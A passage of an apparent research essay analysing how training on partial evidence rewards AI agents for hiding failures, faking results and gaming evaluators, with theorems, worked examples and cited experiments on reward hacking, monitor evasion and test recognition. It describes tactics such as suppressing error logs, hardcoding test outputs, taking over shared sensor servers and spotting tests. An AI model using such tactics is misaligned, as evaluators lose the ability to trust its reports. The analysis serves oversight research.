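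This directly contradicts Millidge, who was reassured by how much language models learn about human values from text. In a discussion that led to the August argument, a commenter agreed that models probably have a decent sense of what people value, but said this knowledge isn't connected to their actions in the way people would like. That seems right. Knowing what a reviewer values helps a model both to serve her well and to fool her, and which it does depends on its training.

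The contrast between skills and goals is less clear for the skill that developers are trying to teach. The repair model that the Qwen Team trained without a monitor for shortcuts also passed less often without using a shortcut than the monitored version did, although it might have been able to fix some of the other bugs properly. A company that wants to sell a repair tool has a strong commercial reason to fix a check that rewards shortcuts. It has less reason to fix one that rewards a slightly overconfident closing report, because customers may well like the report. The August argument is most worrying for flaws of that second kind, where the product gets more capable and no one complains.

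### Does a policy want its reward?

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the AI in the vault as having always been "a reward-getting machine". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this is usually the wrong way to think about reinforcement learning, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward.

Turner imagines an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. A person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Training builds routines for recognising and carrying rubbish. Later the agent becomes clever enough to see that it could press the button itself, and that doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish alone. Since it has come to care about rubbish, it stays away from the button. Some object that training selects agents for high reward. Turner replies that evolution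 selected people for passing on their genes and got people who care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor.

The four premises concern which behaviour becomes common, and none requires a policy to want reward. The robot hand, for example, presumably wanted nothing. Turner's point about a clean floor holds only as long as reward and a clean floor occur together. Once a forged image of the vault gets the top score, the policy no longer has to keep the diamond safe to be rewarded, and each rewarded forgery strengthens whatever produced it.

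His argument does weaken the claim that training will teach agents to forge evidence. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what an agent does. If an agent learns to guard the diamond before it can fake the camera feed, it may never try the fake, and so never earn a reward for it. The SmartVault has no such protection, because its search compares the predicted videos and picks the best one, regardless of the plan that produces it. Agents with a delusion box also lack this protection, because they maximise reward by definition.

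Turner limited his claim to one family of training methods, in which the policy adjusts directly to rewards without planning ahead with a model of the world. One critic considers that family narrow and largely obsolete, and thinks the claim does not apply to language models at all. In 2025 Turner added that he had not understood how pretraining on text affects his claim. A language model can think about its reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and he now thinks that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. It may therefore understand the reward button before it has had time to become attached to anything like clean floors, as the agent with the rubbish did.

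## What training on partial observations selects for

Lang and colleagues analyze mathematically which policies RLHF selects when it rewards appearances. They compare the policy that training would produce, given unlimited feedback, with the best policy. They prove that if training selects a worse policy because it looks better, that policy must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways.

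### How good a history looks

The agent's environment moves from state to state. In one state of the installation task, Nvidia's drivers might be installed. In another, the installation of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips, might have failed. A history $h$ is the full sequence of states in one attempt. Its return $G(h)$ is the sum of the rewards the evaluator would give those states if she saw them. She sees only an observation $o(h)$, such as a log, and several histories can produce the same log.

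She therefore has to guess. Her belief $B(h'\mid o)$ is the probability she gives to each history $h'$ after seeing $o$. It can be any probability distribution, so the analysis does not require her to reason well. Her estimate of the return is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h)=\sum_{h'}B(h'\mid o(h))\,G(h').$$

Lang and colleagues call this the observation return. It measures how good a history looks to her, while $G(h)$ measures how good it was.

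The usual model of an evaluator's choices in RLHF assumes that she sees everything and prefers $h$ to $h'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[G(h)-G(h')]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better attempt. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough comparisons reveal $G$ up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

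An evaluator with partial evidence bases her choices on differences in $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF still treats those choices as judgments of the histories themselves, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, again up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise it. More comparisons would not expose the mistake, because $G_{\text{obs}}$ fits all of them perfectly. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

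### Inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can err in either direction about a history. Its overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+(h)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(h)-G(h)),\qquad E^-(h)=\max(0,\,G(h)-G_{\text{obs}}(h)).$$

A bar over a quantity means its average over the histories that a policy $\pi$ produces. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates it more on average and its observation return is higher. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less on average but its true return is lower.

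Overjustification makes the evaluator less likely to underestimate the agent, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser knows more about it, but they have wasted most of the meeting.

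Neither definition mentions intent, so deceptive inflation covers the drift toward favorable evidence as well as deliberate deception.

The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator uses her beliefs to choose according to the model above, and that the learner has unlimited comparisons. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true return and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ one with the highest observation return. If neither policy is best by the other measure, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

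The proof is short. For every history, $E^+-E^-=G_{\text{obs}}-G$, so for every policy

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=\bar G_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-\bar G(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The left-hand side must also be larger, so $\bar E^+$ went up or $\bar E^-$ went down. An increase in $\bar E^+$ is deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, and a decrease in $\bar E^-$ is overjustification because the policy is also worse.

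This is little more than bookkeeping, which makes the theorem hard to dispute once one accepts its assumptions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it with amounts. Write $\Delta(\pi)=\bar G_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-\bar G(\pi)$ for the evaluator's net error about a policy. Then

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\Delta(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\bar G(\pi^*)-\bar G(\pi_{\text{obs}}).$$

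Training can select a worse policy over a better one only if the evaluator's errors favour the worse policy by at least the difference in their true returns. Errors do harm when they vary with what the agent does, since overrating every policy by the same amount, however large, would not change which one training selects.

### The hidden installation error

The installation example shows how much suspicion it takes to keep an agent from hiding errors. Installing the drivers is worth 1. The agent can then stop, try to install CUDA openly, or try with error messages redirected away from the log. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and leaves the same log either way. An open failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts $5+k$, where $k\ge 0$ is how much the evaluator minds the hiding itself. The total returns are 1 for stopping, 11 for success, $-4$ for an open failure and $-4-k$ for a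 hidden failure.

Suppose the log ends after the drivers. Either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure probability $q$, she values this silent log at

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\,(-4-k)=1-q(5+k).$$

An open failure earns $-4$. Hiding therefore pays as long as $1-q(5+k)>-4$, that is, as long as

$$q<\frac{5}{5+k}.$$

The chance $p$ that the installation succeeds drops out, because hiding changes the log only when the installation fails.

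For $k=1$, the value Lang and colleagues use in their test cases, the threshold is about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures. If she doesn't mind the hiding itself, she would have to be certain to avoid this. Even at $k=5$, where a hidden failure is twice as bad as an open one, she needs to be more than 50% sure. The threshold is this high because a silent log, unlike an error message, leaves some chance that nothing failed. When Lang and colleagues simulated RLHF on this task with $p=0.5$, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts.

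With $p=0.5$, $q=0.5$ and $k=1$, the evaluator values hiding at 4.5 on average, but its true average value is 3. The evaluator correctly values an open attempt at 3.5 on average. Training therefore selects for hiding, which the evaluator overestimates by 1.5 on average. The true value is only 0.5 lower than with an open attempt, because both policies attempt the same installation and differ only in what happens to the error message.

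A more suspicious evaluator can deter hiding, but it can also lead the agent to choose a worse action. When the installation has a 50% chance of success, raising $q$ to 0.9 works, and training selects the open attempt. If the chance is only 10%, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But an evaluator with $q=0.9$ treats stopping as a probable cover-up and scores it $-4.4$, compared with about $-2.9$ for a hidden attempt and $-2.5$ for an open one. Training therefore still selects the open attempt, mainly because the error message proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return by 3.5, seven times the loss from hiding in the 50% case.

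No amount of suspicion produces the right policy when $p$ is above zero but below one third, the range in which stopping is best. A hidden attempt always looks better than stopping, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and earns 11 when it succeeds. Training picks the hidden attempt when the evaluator's suspicion is below the threshold and the open attempt when it is above, and both are worse than stopping in this range.

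Lang and colleagues found the same problem in another task, where the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. An evaluator who thinks silence is 90% likely to mean that NumPy was installed trains the agent to skip it. One who thinks this is only 10% likely trains the agent to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. The agent never learns the right behaviour, which is to install NumPy quietly, because skipping it leaves the same log as a quiet success and can't produce a visible error.

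Skipping NumPy counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. The evaluator would have slightly underrated a quiet success, and an agent that never installs NumPy avoids this. The definition of overjustification therefore includes some policies that give the evaluator no extra information, although the name suggests something narrower.

### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

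Part of the problem is that RLHF misinterprets the evaluator's choices. A learner given her beliefs could attribute her approval to what she thought had happened instead of what did happen. Lang and colleagues ask what would remain uncertain given exact knowledge of $B$ and unlimited comparisons.

Their answer is that another return function $\tilde G$ fits all her choices exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+\text{constant},\qquad \sum_h B(h\mid o)\,G'(h)=0\ \text{ for every observation } o,$$

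where $G'$ must itself be a sum of rewards for states. The possible $G'$ make up what they call the ambiguity. They are changes to the returns that cancel out in the evaluator's mind whatever she sees, so her choices carry no information about them.

The CUDA task has such an ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent redirected errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices determine only the average of their rewards. The true rewards are 10 and 10, but she would make the same choices if an open success earned 0 and one with redirected errors earned 20. An agent trained on those incorrect rewards would learn to redirect errors, and no number of further comparisons would correct them. The NumPy task has no such ambiguity. Its other logs show clearly what happened, and together they determine the value of skipping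 NumPy. The evaluator's belief about silent logs then determines the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues trained policies with and without a correct model of the evaluator in four cases, each with $k=1$ or the corresponding penalty for long logs.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with her belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
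| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop after drivers | Install openly | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Skip NumPy | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

Modelling the evaluator's belief repaired three of the four cases. The ambiguity explains the failure, but it also affects the CUDA case, whose success Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The theory therefore explains two of the repairs. These show little more than that the idea can work, because the environments were very small and the learner knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly.

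The theory also distinguishes noise from blind spots. A noisy observation can still be enough to determine the returns if the noise doesn't erase the statistical differences between histories and the evaluator reasons correctly from a prior that rules nothing out. An effective fake creates a blind spot, where two histories always leave identical evidence. Knowing the evaluator's belief is then not enough by itself to determine the returns, and the learner needs further structure in the rewards, as in the NumPy task.

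In practice, the learner would know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity about which return function explains her choices. If there is ambiguity, a return function that fits her choices perfectly can lead to a policy even worse than the one standard RLHF would have picked.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody holds probabilities over every possible history of a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot is holding a ball. The return of a history is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator values it, and she judges by the features she believes are present. If she approves a film of the robot hand because she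 thinks it has grasped the ball, a learner given this information can reward grasping rather than a hand held in front of the camera. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can occur.

The learner doesn't need her exact list of features either. A richer model is enough if its features translate linearly into hers in a way that agrees with her beliefs. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal to adapt a large pretrained model for this, but they report no experiment. The model would have to predict her beliefs in exactly the cases where they are wrong. More feedback would not make up for a poor model, judging by a related problem in which the learner, not the evaluator, has partial observations. For that problem, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability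 with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the error with one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another, caused by the wrong model, that doesn't.

People's beliefs can also change. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people to think differently about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Developers can therefore improve feedback by telling evaluators what the agent can do, but a model of evaluators' beliefs can also go out of date.

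### How far the theorem reaches

Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knows the agent's policy $\pi$ and reasons perfectly, the average return she infers from her observations equals the true average return, so $\bar G_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\bar G(\pi)$. She could work out this average from the policy alone, without observing anything. Partial evidence is therefore harmful only when the evaluator has mistaken or incomplete beliefs about how the agent behaves.

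*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition somewhat. It studies a person and an assistant who share the same goals but see different things. If the person has a well-calibrated prior over the assistant's possible policies, her beliefs stay calibrated even when the assistant hides observations from her. She becomes less certain but isn't systematically misled.

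This equality is of limited help in training because it applies to averages, while training rewards individual attempts. Suppose the evaluator knows that a policy stops after the drivers in 90 of 100 attempts and tries a hidden installation in the other 10, of which five fail. She sees 95 silent logs and correctly works out that five conceal failures. With $k=1$, she values each silent log at about 0.68. Her average for the policy is exactly right, but each concealed failure receives a reward of 0.68, where an open one would have received $-4$. Training would still favour hiding until it became so common that she thought a silent log more than 83% likely to conceal a failure. She would also have to keep updating her estimates as training changed the policy.

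Emmons and colleagues also show that hiding evidence doesn't prove bad aims, so an auditor who finds suppressed output still has to work out why the assistant suppressed it. A perfectly aligned assistant may have to suppress an observation to pass on something more important, or to learn the person's preferences from her reactions. It may also withhold some information to make her choice easier if she makes more mistakes when fully informed.

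The theorem leaves out the agent's own reports because Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. They mention an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures her that it is growing. An honest agent could use its own messages to clarify an ambiguous log. The analysis also stops at the end of the interaction. *RLHS* (2025) deals with what happens afterwards, when a user acts on what the system told her and finds out whether it was useful, and proposes collecting feedback with that hindsight.

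Training can select the wrong action even if evaluators don't choose by the simple formula assumed here. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best final state looks identical to a worse one, and the action aimed at the best state occasionally produces a visibly different one instead. Whatever preferences the evaluator expresses between the two appearances, training never selects the right action. If she prefers the shared appearance, training selects the action that always produces it, and that action leads to the worse state.

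The theorem concerns optimal policies, which real training seldom finds. But its proof requires only that one policy look better than another while being worse, so the same conclusion holds for any training step that raises the observation return while lowering the true return. The proof doesn't establish how often such steps occur or how much they lower the true return. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) claims to prove a broader result, that any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, but this too depends on how effective the optimisation is.

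### Training models that fall short of optimal

Li and colleagues trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that gave them something to hide. In one task, the models answered factual questions using search, but they could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before training, they used the tool in less than 1% of attempts. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success, they used it in more than 99%, and their rate of success without it fell from 16–33% to zero. This change did not require a large model or an optimal policy.

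The result is weaker evidence about concealment. The trained models presented the forbidden material as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of attempts. In a role-playing task where an agent had a mistake or a bad motive to confess, the largest model's deception rate fell from 69% to 31% after training, according to Li and colleagues' own figures, although they write that training drove deception to nearly 100%, as in their other tasks. The models evidently learned to use the forbidden tool, a very easy shortcut because it supplies the answers, more reliably than they learned to lie.

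Another experiment changed what models believed about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Some versions believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse. These beliefs made only a small difference to how often the early checkpoint broke an explicit promise or fabricated a report, but a much larger difference to how often the late one did. This is consistent with a policy moving toward whatever its evaluator rewards, although two checkpoints from one training run are too few to show how general that is.

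Li and colleagues also propose a way to remove the incentive. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of an attempt and accuses the agent of any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks the accusation against the record. If the evidence supports it, the verifier rewards the monitor and penalises the agent. They prove that every equilibrium of this game has an accurate monitor and an honest agent if the verifier is perfect, at least one of the truly best policies is honest, and the expected penalty for deception exceeds what the agent could gain from the evaluator's errors.

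In the search task, this training cut use of the forbidden tool to zero, and the models succeeded without it in 38% to 47% of attempts. A 3-billion-parameter monitor supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a larger monitor did. Training the monitor mattered because, against a fixed monitor, deception first fell and then rose again as agents found wording that got past it.

The method works by giving someone the whole record, so it wouldn't catch anything the record leaves out. The proof allows the verifier's expected score to be off by at most half the reward for a correct accusation. In the experiments, versions of the verifier within this limit kept the agent from using the tool, and versions that exceeded it failed almost completely. But the measured errors are averages over many accusations, while the proof requires the limit to hold for every possible accusation. If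 a verifier were nearly always right but reliably wrong about one kind of deception, its average error would be within the limit but the guarantee wouldn't hold, and an agent in training would have an incentive to find that kind of deception.

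## Whether faking a good outcome is cheaper than producing one

Partial evidence does little harm when agents find it easier to do the work than to fake it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the real goal, developers may inadvertently build very powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt measurements. Much of the dispute over evaluators is about how often tampering is easier.

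Let $H$ be what an agent must spend to produce the outcome. Let $F$ be its falsification cost, which is what it must spend to make the observation look just as good without the outcome. The spending can be steps, computation, money or failed attempts. If real success earns a reward of $r_H$ and the fake earns $r_F$, measured in the same units as the costs, faking pays better when

$$r_F - F > r_H - H.$$

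When faking a good outcome and producing one earn the same reward, an agent does better by faking if that takes less effort ($F<H$). Effort matters even when developers don't subtract it from the reward, because agents have limited time. A strategy that takes less effort succeeds in more of their attempts, so training rewards it more often.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent tried both strategies. They asked coding agents to build large programs from a written specification and a set of visible tests, then scored the programs on hidden tests that combined features the visible tests checked one at a time. For a task to build a compiler for the programming language C, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler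 and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the agent kept the table because of its higher visible score. The table was shorter than the real compiler, which would have taken still more work to finish.

### Easy, hard and impossible outcomes

An agent has little reason to fake an outcome that is easy to produce. For example, a function that adds two numbers takes one line of code, while faking it with a table of expected answers requires an entry for every test.

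Even when honest work is easy, though, an agent can still choose to fake a result if the fake scores higher. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tables of data and asked them to predict one column. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a single device, and each source shifted its values by a fixed amount that the other columns did not reveal. An honest method could learn the general relationship between the columns but not those shifts. An agent could get a better public score by looking up other rows from the same device, but this does not work for new devices. Across three such tasks, the share of runs judged to be cheating fell from 70.7% to 47.9% as the tables grew from 100 to 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suspect that more data made the general relationship easier to learn. The device task did not follow this pattern, perhaps because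 the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score.

With hard tasks, either cost can be the lower one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, changed the two costs separately. They gave five language models games and puzzles and planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. They cheated less as the answer file became harder to reach. In the easiest version, the instructions gave its location, and in the hardest, the file was encrypted and its key was in a different folder. Two of the models always read the file when the instructions pointed to it and never did otherwise. (Reading a file that the instructions point out is arguably not cheating at all.)

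Hard tasks can also be hard to fake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and attributes this to cheating also being harder on the harder set. Greater difficulty therefore shifts the comparison toward faking only if it raises $H$, the effort of producing a good outcome, by more than $F$, the effort of faking one.

If the outcome is impossible, $H$ is infinite and every apparent success is a fake. Greater skill at honest work helps only by letting the agent recognise sooner that it should give up. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests and found that cheating tended to follow repeated honest failures, though the pattern differed between models. An evaluator who doesn't know that a task is impossible may reward the fake and mark down an agent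 that truthfully reports failure.

Agents don't always fake results they can't achieve honestly. Prasad and colleagues included a task in which coin flips determined the answers, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50%. Their judges found cheating in only 16.3% of these cases. This may be partly because an honest guess still earned a middling score, whereas an honest agent simply fails when tests contradict each other. The judges were also fairly lenient, as they didn't count looking at the answers as cheating if the submitted solution didn't use them.

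### What makes faking expensive

Suppose, for illustration, that producing the real outcome takes 100 units of effort and fooling each sensor takes 10. With one sensor, faking the outcome takes 10 units, much less than producing it, but with twelve sensors it takes 120, which is more. The two take equal effort at ten sensors.

This assumes that the sensors are independent, meaning that the work of fooling one doesn't help with the next. Suppose instead that all twelve send their readings through one server, which costs 15 to take over. For $n$ sensors that cost $c$ each and a shared component that costs $s$, the agent pays

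$$F=\min(nc,\;s).$$

The twelve sensors now protect the evaluator hardly better than one did, because $F$ is 15, and adding a hundred more would not change that. She should get more protection by spending the money on the server or on separate routes for the readings. Sensors can also share a weakness less obvious than a server. If all twelve are cameras of the same model, a flaw in one is probably in the others too.

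*some hacky elk ideas* makes a similar point about a proposal to hold back some sensor data. It suggests that the proposal would work best if the evaluator held back whole kinds of data, and if faking them took separate work from faking everything else. For example, a scale under the diamond would probably add more protection than a thirteenth camera.

Checks chosen at random can make faking expensive without requiring the evaluator to look at everything. Suppose that she reads three of the twelve independent sensors and picks them only after the agent has finished. If the agent has fooled $m$ of them, it escapes with probability

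$$\binom{m}{3}\bigg/\binom{12}{3}.$$

Fooling six sensors costs 60 but works only 9% of the time. Fooling nine costs 90, slightly less than honest work, and works 38% of the time. To succeed three times out of four, the agent has to fool eleven, which costs 110. She gets most of the protection of twelve sensors while reading only three, unless the agent can predict which three she will read or take over a shared server.

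Predictable checks let an agent behave well only while it is being checked. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. As long as the software could recognise the test, Volkswagen did not have to make the cars clean on the road or falsify measurements there.

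If a fake needs upkeep, a longer observation period makes it more expensive. An agent that pays 15 to take over the server and then 1 a day to keep the forged readings plausible will have paid 100 after 85 days. But honest work can need upkeep too, since the diamond still needs guarding, and an automated forgery might need almost none. A long observation period also catches problems that begin late. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them several months after a software update, a delay built in to make detection less likely. A week of testing after the update would have found nothing wrong.

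The pieces of evidence must also agree with one another. If a thief has taken the diamond, a forged video must fit the reading on the scale, the record of who opened the door and the account of the guard. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, an essay on how AI systems could recognise tests, points out that possible contradictions multiply faster than facts do. Among $n$ facts there are

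$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that could conflict, which makes 66 pairs for twelve facts and 4,950 for a hundred. That probably overstates the work involved, because a capable faker need not check the pairs one by one. It could build a detailed model of a vault with the diamond still inside and compute every reading from that model, so that the readings agreed from the start. It would still need to control all the sensors and know enough about the vault to get the model right.

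### What makes faking cheap

Faking is easy when evaluators check little relative to the size of the task. The agent with the compiler table needed one stored answer per visible test, so its work depended on the number of tests, whereas the work of writing a real compiler depends on the language. In *SpecBench*, the shorter projects averaged 5,100 lines in their reference solutions and 53 visible tests, while the longest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests. The longest projects therefore required about nine times as much honest work, but an agent would have needed to fake almost the same amount of evidence.

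Zhao and colleagues found that scores on visible tests exceeded scores on hidden tests by more on larger projects. Most of the difference came from program features that worked separately but not together, and deliberate cheating was rare. An agent can write a program with this flaw without trying to fool the person relying on the visible tests, but passing them this way still takes less work than building a program that works.

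Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap between their visible and hidden scores. On a database project, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 when the agents could also see tests that combined features, but on the compiler, more visible tests widened it by 25 points. Honest work has to pass the additional tests too, so they can raise $H$ as well as $F$.

Reuse can make an expensive fake cheap. For a second illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a method of faking costs 500 to find and 1 each time to use, while honest work costs 100 a task. After $n$ tasks, faking is cheaper overall if

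$$500+n<100n,$$

which is true from the sixth task on. After five tasks, the faker has spent 505 and the honest worker 500. After six, the totals are 506 and 600, and after a hundred they are 600 and 10,000.

Evaluators can reverse this by finding the weakness and repairing it, because the agent then has to find a new method. If they usually do so within five tasks, honest work still takes slightly less effort. A weakness that is very hard to find isn't necessarily safe to leave alone, because an agent may be able to exploit it many times before anyone notices. Roth and colleagues saw some of this in runs of ten Wordle games in which models remembered earlier games. A model often took several games to find the planted answer, but once it had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

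### The same question with the roles reversed

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* considers people who want to fake an environment to find out whether a capable AI with bad aims would misuse a real opportunity, without giving it one. The AI in the essay behaves well unless it is confident that it isn't in a test. It judges this by estimating what its situation would have cost to fake and asking whether any likely tester would have spent that much.

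Some tests obviously take little time or money to set up. A message claiming that the sender has seized a nuclear arsenal, and asking the AI whether to use it to make the AI ruler of the world, takes about a minute to type. Running a familiar benchmark might cost a few hundred dollars. But suppose the AI is helping a leading laboratory build its next model, and has access to what seem to be years of research data, internal messages and the weights of unreleased models. It could reasonably conclude that no outsider would have made all of that up.

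The testers have to get every relevant detail right because the AI needs to find only one inconsistency. It can choose at random where to look, so preparing a few places well isn't enough. Even a false date is hard to maintain if the AI has open access to the internet. Online shops may be advertising Christmas goods when it's supposed to be summer, and some public records amount to cryptographic signatures on the current date.

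In this situation the AI is the evaluator and people shape what it sees. If people find it too hard to fake a rich environment for an AI, an AI might find it just as hard to fake one for people. That is a fairly good argument against expecting a complete and lasting deception, like the one in Christiano's story where every report stayed excellent while the machines took over. It is a much weaker argument against expecting smaller fakes.

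Testers must invent nearly everything the AI sees, but an agent hiding a failed repair can remove one error message and leave the rest of the log, the company and its customers as they are. The essay itself says that insiders can test much more easily. A laboratory that already uses a model in its research can test it with real data and tasks, which an outside academic would have to fabricate. An agent that works inside a company has the same advantage when it hides something there.

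Even an insider has to deal with the traces that real events leave. In the essay's example, a researcher wants to test whether models would sabotage a grant proposal, and uses one already sent to the funder. The researcher must hide from the models the confirmation email, the ticked item in a task manager and the status page on the funder's website. An agent trying to hide a failure would have to find and alter similar traces, and could easily miss one.

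A code reviewer with ten minutes and a summary is also much easier to fool than the AI in the essay, which is clever, suspicious and able to examine whatever it likes. The essay discusses deliberately reducing the quality of real camera images to the level that testers can forge. Organisations that judge an AI's work from blurry video or brief reports unintentionally make faking easier for the AI in the same way.

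The essay calls its main claim a conjecture. It has no formal account of how the resources needed for a convincing test grow with the complexity and stakes of a task, and describes this as an important open problem. The same gap affects any estimate of the resources an AI would need to fool people. In computer security, these requirements have kept changing. Kovařík and colleagues describe an arms race in which viruses try to tell real targets from honeypots, decoys set up by antivirus companies, and the companies respond with more sophisticated decoys.

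### Which cost will fall faster

Those who expect honest work to win can argue that producing a good outcome is the easiest way to produce consistent evidence of one. A diamond that is still in the vault shows up on every camera, weighs the right amount and satisfies a jeweller without any extra effort from the agent. Each additional sensor makes faking harder but usually creates no extra work for an honest agent, and evaluators can add sensors even after a fake has begun. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes several proposals based on a similar hope that further sensors or experiments, which an AI could help people design, would reveal tampering with one sensor. The post then gives counterexamples intended to show that such approaches would fail.

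Those who expect faking to be easier than honest work can accept all of this for today's systems and still argue that greater capability will reduce $F$ faster than $H$. In the example with twelve independent sensors, honest work takes 100 units of effort and faking takes 120. Suppose that each new generation of AI halves the effort of faking but cuts the effort of honest work by only a quarter. After one generation, faking takes 60 units and honest work takes 75, so faking is now easier. If the rates were reversed, faking would take 90 units and honest work 50, and the evaluator would be safer than before.

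As AI improves, faking a good outcome might well get easier faster than producing one when the outcome is physical. A drug trial needs patients and months of waiting, however clever the researchers are, but inventing plausible results takes only computation. This argument is weaker for software, where honest work is also mostly computation. Evaluators can use more capable AI too, and may make each sensor harder to fool. This uncertainty is one reason Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors.

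The other argument for faking is that no single agent has to pay for finding a method. Training involves a huge number of attempts, and it can reinforce a method that any one of them stumbles on. If a method turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts, the probability that it turns up at least once in 50,000 is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000}\approx 99.3\%.$$

In the reuse example, an agent working on a single task would never spend 500 to find a method that saves it 99. Training can still find the method, because the 500 is spread over every attempt.

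A policy that finds a way to fake a good outcome once by chance won't necessarily adopt it. One rewarded attempt changes the policy only slightly, and if honest attempts already get the full reward, faking has no advantage over them. The danger is greater on tasks where honest attempts mostly fail, because a successful fake then gets more reward than most other attempts. Independent sensors protect against accidental discovery as well as deliberate planning, since a policy is far less likely to fool twelve separate sensors at once by accident than to change a single file.

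### Measuring both costs

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the effort needed to fake success with the effort needed to achieve it, on the same tasks and with successively more capable models. They could make two versions of each task. In one, they would close every known way to cheat and measure how much effort a model needs to succeed honestly. In the other, they would make honest success impossible and measure how much effort it needs to produce evidence that the evaluator accepts. The results would show which kind of effort falls faster as capability grows. Researchers would also need to measure the effort of finding a way to fake success separately from the effort of reusing it, and to vary how much the evaluator checks.

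No study here does all of this. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, come closest to measuring the effort itself. They assume that models exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at different points, force it to answer, and record the reward it would get. A model that works out a mathematics problem needs most of its reasoning to earn the reward, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn it near the beginning, even if it goes on to write a long, plausible-looking solution. The method detects cheating well in their experiments, but it measures effort as a fraction of the reasoning the model wrote, which makes it hard to compare effort between models. It also leaves out the effort it took to find the loophole during training.

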